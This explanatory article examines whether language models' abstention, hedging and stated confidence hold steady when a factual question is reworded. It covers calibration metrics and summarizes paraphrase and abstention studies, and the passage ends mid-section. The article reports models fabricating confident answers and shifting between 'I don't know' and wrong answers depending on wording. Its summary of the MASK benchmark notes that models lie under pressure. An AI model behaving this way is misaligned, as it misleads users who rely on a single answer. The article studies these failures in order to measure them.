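# Do a language model's honesty and calibration survive paraphrases of the same question?

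## What would it mean for honesty to survive a rewording?

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. Its developers then train it further on example requests and responses, a step called instruction tuning, so that it acts as an assistant. People ask these models factual questions in many different wordings. Researchers have long studied whether models answer "I don't know" when they lack the information. A narrower question is whether this depends on the wording, so that one user gets an honest "I don't know" while another, asking about the same fact, gets an invented answer.

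As an invented example, suppose a county archive holds the name of the first keeper of the Orran Point lighthouse, but the name appears nowhere in a model's training text. One user asks "Who was the first keeper of the Orran Point lighthouse?" and the model replies that it does not know. Another types "Name the first person to keep the light at Orran Point" and the model replies that it was probably a man called Mackay. A third asks "Which person first served as keeper of the lighthouse at Orran Point?" and the model replies that Thomas Gearie took the post in 1847 and held it for 31 years.

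These wordings are paraphrases because they ask for the same information under the same assumptions, so the same answers are right. A question and its checked paraphrases form a paraphrase set. "I don't know" is abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. "Probably Mackay" is hedging, which means answering in words that mark doubt. Gearie and his 31 years are fabrication, which means invented content that the model presents as fact. If the model had added "I am 90% sure", that would be its stated confidence, the level of certainty it reports in its own text.

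Studies differ on where abstaining ends and hedging begins. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) grades "I am not sure" and other signs of high uncertainty as abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) does not grade a hedged best guess, such as "Most likely red", as abstention. A reply like "I'm not sure, probably Mackay" could therefore count as abstention under the first rule but not the second. The second, stricter rule is better for comparing wordings, because a user can act on "probably Mackay" but not on "I don't know".

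All of this is separate from accuracy. A model can abstain on a question it would have got right, and a hedged answer can be correct. A model can also give the same wrong answer with the same high confidence, such as "Thomas Gearie, 95% sure", to every wording in the set.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a truthful answer as one that matches the facts and an honest answer as one that matches the speaker's own beliefs. But nobody can simply look up what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the concept of honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

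Researchers therefore infer belief from behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model a neutral question three times, treated a consistent answer as its belief, and checked whether the model contradicted that belief when pressured to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), which is good evidence that the two should be measured separately. But when the neutral answers conflicted, Ren and colleagues recorded "no belief", and these cases could not count as lies. The honesty score therefore only partly tests a model whose answers change with the wording.

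In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) defined an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it does not know, which is closer to the lighthouse case. They sorted replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know", and judged what a model knows by whether it can produce the right answer.

### Calibration and its two usual scores

Stated confidence needs its own test. A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition:

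$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure the shortfall on a finite set of *n* answers, researchers sort the answers into *M* bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE):

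$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

The Brier score works answer by answer. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer *i*, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

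$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

In the Brier score, where lower is better, a wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum and one at 50% adds 0.25. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they really expected. His version sums over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure.

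ECE lacks the property Brier wanted. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions on which half of all answers were correct and an estimator that reported 50% confidence every time. Its ECE was zero, even though it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.25, compared with zero for an estimator that reported 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

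Both scores are averages over many questions, so neither can show whether a model's confidence stays the same when someone rewords a single question. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 200 questions under two wordings, and 150 of them are right. Under the first wording, it states 75% confidence on every question. Under the second, it states 90% on 100 questions, of which it gets 90 right, and 60% on the other 100, of which it gets 60 right. The ECE is zero under both wordings, even though the stated confidence differs by 15 points on every question.

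### The invariance requirement

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put the demand in one line. If *T* is a change that preserves meaning, a reliable system *f* should satisfy

$$f(x) = f(T(x))$$

Faghih and colleagues compare the outcomes of a model's replies (correct, wrong or abstained) rather than their exact words. A change of outcome between two wordings of the same question is a flip. For confidence, Xia and colleagues hold the answer fixed and allow the scores under any two equivalent prompts to differ by at most a small ε.

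Measuring flips also requires a baseline, because many models generate their words partly at random, so asking the identical question twice can produce two different outcomes. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor. Faghih and colleagues avoided sampling noise by using deterministic decoding, in which the model makes no random choices.

A model that abstains on every question satisfies the equation, so satisfying it is not enough. The goal is intent-level consistency, meaning that the model shows the same honest behaviour for every wording of a request and different behaviour when the request itself differs. Testing whether behaviour changes with the request requires matched pairs of nearly identical questions, only one of which has an answer.

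*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed two kinds of test from software testing. In an invariance test the output should stay the same, and in a directional test it should change in a known way. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to facts, using 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of relation. BERT-large, a leading text model of the time, gave matching answers on 61% of pattern pairs. A baseline that always gave the most common answer scored 100% on consistency but 23% on accuracy.

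### Which rewordings demand the same behaviour?

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" change very different things. The table ranks these changes by how much of the original request they preserve. The example wordings are again invented.

| Change | Example | Should behaviour stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict paraphrase | "Name the first person to keep the light at Orran Point." | Yes |
| Answer format | The original question plus "Reply with a name only." | Mostly, but the format may leave no room for doubt |
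| Tone or social framing | "hey, any idea who first kept the Orran Point light?" | The choice to answer or abstain, yes; the manner may differ |
| Pressure or presupposition | "Gearie was the first keeper, as everyone knows. Confirm it." | No; the right reply may be to reject the claim |

Strict paraphrases are the only rewordings that clearly require a model to behave identically, because only they preserve everything that affects the right reply: the information requested, the assumptions, the available replies and the consequences of a mistake.

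A change in answer format can change whether a model should answer, even when the question stays the same. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that stated a scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. If that chance is 80%, the model should answer the question at *t* = 0.75 and abstain on the same question at *t* = 0.9.

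The models did nearly the reverse of this. With *t* fixed at 0.75, adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Some of the increase from the added line is defensible, since it made abstaining an explicit option. But the models reacted so strongly to the reply instruction and so little to the stakes that they seem to be following a surface cue, a feature of the text that can trigger a behaviour whatever the question.

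It is less clear whether a change of tone should count as a paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues include formal, casual, polite and confident rewordings if the meaning survives their checks. That is reasonable for factual questions, because someone who asks casually for the keeper's name wants the same name as someone who asks formally. But their flip rates therefore mix tonal changes with purely structural ones. A casual tone might also reasonably invite a rougher guess, so a shift from abstaining to hedging is weaker evidence of a fault when the tone has changed than under a strict paraphrase.

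Adding social pressure to a prompt usually also changes what the prompt asks for. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier assistant turn lowered abstention by 32 points for the model Gemma when the evidence was neutral, while an insisting user raised it by 41 points for gpt-oss. These opposite effects could reflect two kinds of social influence, but the insisting user also asked the model to confirm a claim, and a model that cannot confirm a claim from the evidence has good reason to decline. Because the experiment changed the speaker and the wording together, it cannot separate the two explanations.

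Even careful researchers find it hard to keep the meaning fixed when they reword a prompt. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five versions of each type of pushback against a model's answer. Models appeared to abandon their answer 0.9% of the time with one version and 25% to 30% of the time with three others, which had dropped the explicit request to reconsider. On a second grading, 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, turned out to be objections to the premise, such as a model replying that it had no friends when told that its friends disagreed.

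### Two standards of honesty

Even for strict paraphrases, "the same honest behaviour" can mean two things, because a model's recall may itself depend on the wording.

Under a per-wording standard, a model's behaviour need only match what it can recall when asked in that particular wording. Yang and colleagues use a definition of this kind. They count a reply as honest only if the model can answer the question and does so correctly, or cannot answer it and says "I don't know". Their definition applies to a specific string of words, so whether the model can answer is judged separately for each paraphrase. In one of their training methods, they sampled ten replies to a question as worded and treated it as known if at least one was correct.

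An all-wordings standard asks for more. Every reply in the paraphrase set must be honest, and the outcomes must also agree.

A model can meet the per-wording standard and fail the other. In a variant of the lighthouse story, the keeper's name did appear in the training text, in a sentence much like the first wording. Under that wording the model recalls the name and gives it, so *k* = 1, *c* = 1, and their product is 1. Under the second wording the model does not recall the name and says so, so *k* = −1, *c* = −1, and the product is also 1. Both replies are honest by the per-wording definition, but the outcome has changed from correct to abstained, so *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*T*(*x*)).

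Such cases are common, at least in older models. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, call a fact prompt-agnostic if a model gets it right under every wording, prompt-sensitive if under only some, and unanswerable if under none. On the patterns from Elazar and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 answered 34% of queries correctly under one randomly chosen wording and 55% under at least one wording. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large could retrieve about 66% of facts with at least one pattern and 30% with all of them. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction, placing knowledge within a model's "parametric" boundary if at least one wording brings it out, and within the "outward" boundary only if every tested wording does.

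A correct answer under just one of many wordings is decent evidence that a model knows the answer when the answer is a name, because names are hard to guess. It is poor evidence for true-or-false questions. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaMA2 to judge statements, it accepted 36% of a set of false statements under at least one wording, not far below the 44% it accepted from a set of true ones.

A model can also answer consistently without being honest. If it names Thomas Gearie under every wording but has no stored fact to draw on, it satisfies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)) and fails both standards. In the opening example, where the model had never seen the name, the answer "Gearie" also fails both, while "I don't know" passes the per-wording test. "Probably Mackay" is honest to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers the model marks "probably" are right about as often as the word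 suggests.

The per-wording standard can fairly be called a standard of honesty, since a person who recalls a name only after a question is rephrased was not lying when they said they didn't know it. But a user normally asks once, and an abstention doesn't show that another phrasing would have produced the answer. The all-wordings standard is therefore the relevant one for someone relying on the reply. To meet it, a model has to learn to retrieve the fact under every wording. Abstaining under every wording would make the outcomes agree, but where the model can recall the name, "I don't know" gives *k* = 1 and *c* = −1, so the reply is no longer honest.

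## Does a model that says "I don't know" to one wording say it to the others?

A model that says "I don't know" to one wording usually says it to the others, at least if it abstains often. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, abstained on more than half the questions in a test of obscure facts. When researchers reworded the questions it had abstained on, abstention remained its most common reply for more than nine in ten of them. But for between a fifth and a third of the questions it had answered in the original wording, its most common reply to the rewordings was to abstain.

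However, a user who asks only once sees a single reply, which may not be the model's most common one across paraphrases. About a third of GPT-4o's paraphrase sets contained more than one outcome, and the share was higher for some smaller models.

### Abstention on a single wording

Many models fail to abstain when they should, even on a question's original wording. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog, but the prescription is per kilogram and the question leaves out the dog's weight. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on a medical set.

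Larger models did hardly any better. Meta's Llama 3.1 had about the same average recall with 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) as with 405 billion. Kirichenko and colleagues also scored generously, counting caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now about two years old.

Each question in AbstentionBench has only one wording, so a model with 60% recall might recognise 60% of the unanswerable questions however they are worded. It might instead abstain on any of them under some wordings and answer under others.

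### The paraphrase experiment

Faghih and colleagues ran an experiment that can tell these two kinds of model apart. They used four datasets: 1,129 short-answer questions about obscure facts from SimpleQA, 511 questions that invite popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and 989 and 152 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two 8-billion-parameter Llama models from Meta, and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. Six of the Qwen models are from the Qwen-3 family and range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

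GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included one tip, either structural (reorder the clauses, swap in a synonym) or tonal. A program removed any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that the remaining ones asked for the same information, and a separate model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Human annotators agreed with this pipeline on 92% to 98% of a sample, depending on the dataset. On GSM8K, where the paper gives a count, about eight paraphrases per question remained on average.

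For the two factual datasets, four judge models labelled each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted (an abstention). A label counted only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI judges. Decoding was deterministic, so a change of label between paraphrases of the same question should come from the wording.

Faghih and colleagues then computed four quantities that matter here:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the outcome under the original wording differs from the most common outcome across the paraphrases.
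- The non-determinism rate is the share of paraphrase sets with at least two different outcomes. The name is confusing for models that make no random choices, so "mixed sets" is used below.
- $A_{\text{any}}$ is the share of questions that the model gets right under at least one paraphrase.
- $A_{\text{strict}}$ is the share that it gets right under every paraphrase.

Suppose a model abstains on the original question about the Orran Point lighthouse. Across eight paraphrases, it abstains on five, gives a wrong name on two and gives the right name on one. This is not a mismatch, because abstention is still the most common outcome. The set is mixed, though, and counts towards $A_{\text{any}}$ but not $A_{\text{strict}}$.

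### Small shifts in the average, large shifts underneath

SimpleQA is the most useful of the four datasets for studying abstention because its questions are hard enough that even the best of these models often lacked the answer. The table gives results for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Correct, original wording | Abstained, original wording | Abstained, average over paraphrases | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
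| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 5.0% | 24.8% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 3.5% | 57.5% | 54.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1% | 62.4% | 68.9% | 47.2% |

Average abstention rates can hide how much wording affects a model. Paraphrasing moved the average by 11 points at most, and by less than 3 for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3 8B. Yet a third of LLaMA-3 8B's paraphrase sets were mixed, meaning that it abstained on some wordings and answered others. On TruthfulQA, the average abstention rate of Qwen-3 4B rose by less than one point, but 47% of its sets were mixed.

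On SimpleQA, abstention rose under paraphrase for 10 of the 13 models, mainly in place of wrong answers. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell by 5.3 points and its correct answers by 2.4, while Qwen-3 14B's fell by 9.0 and 1.2 points. SimpleQA is public, so some models may have seen the original questions in training, but if they had memorised the answers, rewording should mainly have reduced their correct answers. It looks as if something about the original wording encouraged these models to attempt an answer whether or not they had one. The paraphrases may also have been slightly vaguer than the originals, which would make abstaining a little more reasonable.

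The share of mixed sets is a strict measure, because a set counts as mixed even if only one paraphrase out of eight has a different outcome. On average, 88% of GPT-4o's replies within a set had the same outcome. The published shares are also probably too low. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o was right under at least one paraphrase for 72.2% of questions and under all of them for 40.2%, so at least 32% of its sets must be mixed, but the paper's main figure is 28.3%. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, rates in the appendix imply about 45%, compared with the published 33.8%. Faghih and colleagues do not explain the difference.

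Another measure in their appendix is closer to what users would notice. It is the chance that two wordings, drawn at random from the same set, lead to different outcomes. With $P_l$ for the share of wordings in the set that lead to outcome *l*, this chance is

$$1 - \sum_{l} P_l^2$$

Averaged over SimpleQA, this chance was 14% for GPT-4.1, 16% for GPT-4o, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for Qwen-3 1.7B. The chance for two different wordings is slightly higher, because the formula includes cases where the same wording is drawn twice.

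### Switching between abstention and a wrong answer

A model with a mixed set can still meet the per-wording standard of honesty if it recalls a name under only some wordings and admits that it doesn't know under the others. Faghih and colleagues emphasize these cases. They treat the gap between $A_{\text{any}}$ and $A_{\text{strict}}$ as knowledge that a model has but cannot reliably retrieve, and they tried to recover some of it by having models paraphrase a question before answering.

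That explanation can't account for the results of Qwen-3 1.7B, which answered about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Its $A_{\text{any}}$ was 2.4%, so at most 2.4% of its sets contained a correct answer under any paraphrase. But 47.2% of its sets were mixed. So in at least 44.8% of sets, or about 95% of the mixed ones, the model abstained under some wordings, answered wrongly under others, and never gave the right answer.

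Some of those wrong answers could be honest mistakes, where the model learned a false fact that it repeats only under certain wordings. The three labels also don't distinguish a hedged guess from a confident invention. Still, across the paraphrases Qwen-3 1.7B gave more than 30 wrong answers for every right one. It had almost no relevant knowledge, and whether it said "I don't know" often depended on the wording.

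For stronger models, the published rates make it possible to work out how often the same thing happened. GPT-4o's mismatch rate on SimpleQA was 19.1%. It was right on 19.8% of the original questions, and for 31.9% of those the most common outcome across paraphrases was something other than a correct answer. That accounts for 6.3% of all questions. It was not right on the other 80.2%, and for 3.6% of those the most common outcome was a correct answer, which accounts for another 2.9%. The remaining mismatches involve no correct answer on either side:

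$$19.1\% - 6.3\% - 2.9\% = 9.9\%$$

So on about one question in ten, GPT-4o abstained under the original wording and usually answered wrongly under the paraphrases, or the reverse. The same calculation gives about 5% of questions for GPT-4.1, 13% for Qwen-3 14B, 14% for LLaMA-3 8B, 17% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for Qwen-3 1.7B. These cases matter most for honesty, because failing to retrieve the right answer under one of the wordings doesn't explain them.

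The rates also show how well an abstention holds up. Going by the most common outcome, GPT-4o abstained on 65.6% of questions, compared with 55.8% under the original wording. Let *out* be the share of all questions on which it abstained under the original wording but had a different most common outcome across the paraphrases, and let *in* be the share for which the opposite was true. Then

$$\textit{in} - \textit{out} = 9.8\%, \qquad \textit{in} + \textit{out} \le 19.1\%$$

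The first line follows from the rise in abstention, and the second holds because every such change is also a mismatch. Together they limit *out* to at most about 4.7% of all questions, or 8% of those on which GPT-4o originally abstained. They also put *in* between 9.8% and 14.5% of all questions, or 22% to 33% of those it originally answered.

GPT-3.5 also kept abstention as its most common outcome on at least 91% of the questions where it had first abstained, and LLaMA-3 8B did so on about 85%. LLaMA-3 8B's average abstention rate still moved by less than 3 points because its changes nearly cancelled out. It switched from abstention to another outcome on 8% to 9% of all questions, and from another outcome to abstention on about 6%.

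GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 models on SimpleQA, abstained least consistently across paraphrases of these four. It abstained on only 11.7% of the original questions, and for between a fifth and just over half of those, abstention was not the most common outcome across the paraphrases. This may be partly because more of a model's abstentions are borderline when it rarely abstains. Some of these changes were improvements, since the paraphrases sometimes led GPT-4.1 to the correct answer.

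### Do larger models and long reasoning help?

Averaged over all four datasets, mismatch rates were lower for larger Qwen-3 models and for Qwen-3 models in reasoning mode, where the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before replying. The results for SimpleQA alone are less encouraging.

| Qwen-3 model | Abstained, no reasoning | Abstained, with reasoning | Mismatch, no reasoning | Mismatch, with reasoning |
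|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 62.4% | 21.1% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4B | 48.5% | 26.6% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8B | 49.0% | 57.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14B | 24.8% | 60.0% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32B | 28.0% | 46.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Without reasoning, the larger models were more consistent but gave wrong answers much more often. Between the 1.7B and 32B models, mismatch fell from 22% to 15% and abstention fell from 62% to 28%. Accuracy rose only from 1% to 4%, while wrong answers rose from 37% to 68% of replies.

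Without reasoning, the smallest model looks stable only because it abstained on nearly everything. Similarly, Qwen-2.5 7B abstained 97% of the time and had 5% mixed sets. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1-mini had the fewest mixed sets of the four OpenAI models, 18%, but answered 80% of the original questions wrongly. Ranking models by consistency alone would put it well above GPT-4o, which abstained on most of what it didn't know.

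Reasoning raised the mismatch rate on SimpleQA for four of the six models, but lowered it on TruthfulQA and GSM8K for all six. This is probably because a model can solve a mathematics problem or notice a misconception by reasoning step by step, but can't work out an obscure fact, such as the name of a lighthouse keeper, that way. The comparison isn't exact because the judges agreed on fewer of the replies with reasoning, which left 813 to 887 usable questions, compared with over 1,000 without it.

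The effect of reasoning on abstention itself also varied. It made the three smaller Qwen-3 models abstain much less and the three larger ones abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues found a more uniform decline, averaging 24%, when they compared two models trained for reasoning with the models they were built from. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 family on instructions to robots that called for abstention, and reports that more reasoning effort again meant less abstention, while model size made little difference.

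The disagreement may come from the kind of question. Many AbstentionBench questions leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight, and a model trained to reach a solution can invent the detail and carry on. SimpleQA questions are complete, and a larger model that tries to recall the answer at length may be more likely to detect that it can't. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

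### Methods for detecting what a model doesn't know

Developers can use a separate method to judge whether a model knows the answer, and have the model abstain if the judgment is that it doesn't, rather than rely on the model to say so. This would help with rewording only if the judgment stayed the same across wordings.

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Four rely on the model's own replies. Depending on the method, the model states its confidence, judges whether its answer was right, says whether it needs more information, or answers a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" added to the options. The fifth method uses the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the sixth trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity.

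All the questions were multiple choice, with 1,000 from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Zhao and colleagues inserted extra spaces, introduced typos, or shuffled the answer options, which are even smaller changes than a paraphrase. In another variant, they put one solved example before the question.

They measured stability in two main ways. The simpler one is the share of questions on which the verdict stayed the same. The stricter one looks at overlap. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sets of questions that a method marks as unknown before and after a change, the overlap is

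$$\frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

A method can give mostly the same verdicts after a prompt changes and still abstain on different questions. With the "none of the above" method on Mistral-7B, inserting spaces left 93% of verdicts on MMLU unchanged. But the method marked few questions as unknown, and of those it marked either time, it marked only 25% both times. The 25% is more relevant to abstention because it covers only the questions on which the model would have abstained at least once.

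Shuffling the options was usually more disruptive than adding spaces or typos. When Llama-3.1 8B had to state its confidence, shuffling changed 26% of the verdicts, and the overlap was just 20%. Adding a single solved example could have an even larger effect. When Mistral-7B was asked whether it needed more information, the example cut the overlap to 2%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model copied the example's answer to that question, which was "No".

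As in the paraphrase experiment, average scores hid most of this. Abstain F1, the standard score for such methods, combines the share of marked questions that the model didn't know with the share of unknown questions that the method marked. When Mistral-7B judged its own answers, the score was 0.50 for both the original and the altered prompts. Yet a combined measure of overlap, covering both known and unknown questions, was only 0.46 after shuffling, with about as many verdicts improving as getting worse.

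The model's answer could also change when the verdict on whether it knew the answer stayed the same. On Mistral-7B, the solved example had almost no effect on the method based on answer probability, which had a combined overlap of 0.97. But among the questions this method classified as known both times, the model gave the same answer only 68% of the time.

The six methods also often contradicted each other. On Mistral-7B, stated confidence and "none of the above" reached the same verdict on 54% of MMLU questions but only 7% of HellaSwag questions. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so 7% means that one method accepted nearly everything while the other rejected nearly everything. The largest disagreements probably reflect badly chosen thresholds more than what the models know. Some methods mark a question as unknown when a score falls below a threshold, and Zhao and colleagues found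 that the usual procedure sometimes set this as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Replacing these extreme values with 0.5 raised the combined overlap for stated confidence on HellaSwag, after shuffling, from 0.05 to 0.48.

Larger models did not reliably give more consistent verdicts. The "none of the above" method was most consistent on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and less consistent on the 70-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the methods rather than the models. That is fair when a threshold causes it, but the distinction is less clear for methods that ask the model a question, because a model that says it is confident and then says it is unsure after someone shuffles the options has changed its own report.

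### Newer models

No one appears to have published a test of whether the frontier models of late 2026 still say "I don't know" when a question is paraphrased, though recent work covers parts of the question.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Every question had an option to abstain and came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

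Wilcox and colleagues call it false abstention when a model abstains although the correct answer is listed. That term is too harsh as a judgment of honesty, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding is right to say so whatever the options are. Such a model also can't tell when the correct answer has been removed, so it isn't necessarily a fault if its abstentions rise only a little when that happens. The differences between models are harder to excuse, because on the same questions some current models almost never admit ignorance and others do so most of the time.

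Plain rewording may be less of a problem for newer models when they have the information they need. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other models on several forms of 350 logic problems, none of which called for abstention. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the problems in their basic form, but was consistent across all forms of a problem in only 86.6% of cases. Most models handled a switch to the passive voice most easily and had more trouble with changes to the logical structure, such as double negation.

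In the most worrying recent result, De and Pavuluri (2026, *Refusal Is Not Robustness*) asked seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate speakers' pain from transcripts. The speakers had read neutral sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water, so their words gave no way of knowing how much pain they felt. Under cooperative prompts, six of the seven models abstained at least 99% of the time. De and Pavuluri then pressured the models by invoking a physician's authority and ruling out abstention, in three phrasings that they treat as equivalent. One model's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the phrasing. A drop in abstention under pressure would not by itself show sensitivity to paraphrase, but this variation does, because all three phrasings gave the same order.

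## Do stated confidence and hedging hold steady when the wording changes?

A model can be perfectly calibrated under two wordings and still state different confidence in the same answer, which can affect which answers a user sees. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 100 questions under both wordings, getting 45 of the first 50 right and 25 of the other 50. It states 90% confidence on the first 50 and 50% on the rest under wording A, but 70% on all 100 under wording B.

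| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Answers withheld if the model abstains below 60% confidence | 50 | 0 |
| Share of the remaining answers that are right | 90% | 70% |

Stated confidence differs by 20 points on every question. The ECE misses this, but the Brier score registers it. In a calibrated group with confidence *c*, a share *c* of the answers is right and adds $(1-c)^2$ each, while the rest are wrong and add $c^2$ each, so the group averages

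$$c(1-c)^2 + (1-c)c^2 = c(1-c)$$

Under wording A this gives 0.09 for one half and 0.25 for the other, or 0.17 overall. Under wording B it gives 0.21.

Even the Brier score can stay the same when the model's confidence on individual questions changes. Suppose that under a wording C the model again states 90% on 50 questions and 50% on the other 50, but 25 questions it got right have moved from the first group to the second, and 25 others it got right have moved the other way. The stated confidence has then changed by 40 points on half the questions. The ECE, the Brier score and the number of withheld answers all stay the same, because each group contains as many right answers as under wording A.

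In experiments published so far, a model's stated confidence usually changes little when only the instructions for answering change, and more when the request for a confidence figure is reworded. Some of this steadiness is uninformative, because many models state close to 100% confidence whatever they answer. There is little evidence on how rewording the question itself affects stated confidence, and the results are inconsistent. There is almost no evidence on how it affects hedging words.

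### Should confidence ever change with the wording?

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that confidence in a given answer should be the same under every equivalent wording, because the wording does not change the fact in question. They draw on an old betting argument. Suppose a gambler relies on a model that is 90% confident that Thomas Gearie was the first keeper at Orran Point when asked one way, and 70% confident when asked another. After the first answer, the gambler will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Gearie was the first keeper. After the second, the gambler will sell the same ticket for 70 cents. Anyone who makes both trades with the gambler gains 20 cents, whoever the first keeper was.

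The argument applies only if the answer stays the same. If a paraphrase changes the answer from Gearie to Mackay, the two confidence figures are for different answers and need not match.

A model's accuracy can also depend heavily on the wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five versions of each prompt. Mistral-7B's accuracy on a sentiment task ranged over 50 percentage points across four of these versions, which varied the phrasing, the order of the instructions, the framing and whether solved examples were included. If the model had stated the same confidence every time, it could not have been calibrated under all four. Constant confidence can therefore conflict with calibration under each wording, much as the all-wordings standard of honesty conflicts with the per-wording standard. The betting argument seems decisive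 for a single fixed answer, so the most informative experiments hold the answer fixed.

### Rewording the instruction

Xia and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They compared ten methods for getting a confidence score on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They took 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets, kept the original wording, and changed only the instruction around the questions. The ten instructions included "Answer the question as short as possible" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question".

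Their first measure, robustness, takes the confidence scores for one question under all the instructions that led to the same answer as the default instruction. With $\text{Std}_i$ for the standard deviation of these scores on question *i*,

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}_i$$

Stability uses the same formula but keeps the instruction fixed. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness. The standard deviation is calculated over the largest group of answers that mean the same thing, such as "Gearie" and "Thomas Gearie".

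Sensitivity checks that confidence does change when the meaning of the answer changes. Let $L_i$ be the largest group of equivalent answers to question *i* and $S_i$ the smallest. Let $D(A, B)$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group *A* and one from group *B*. Then

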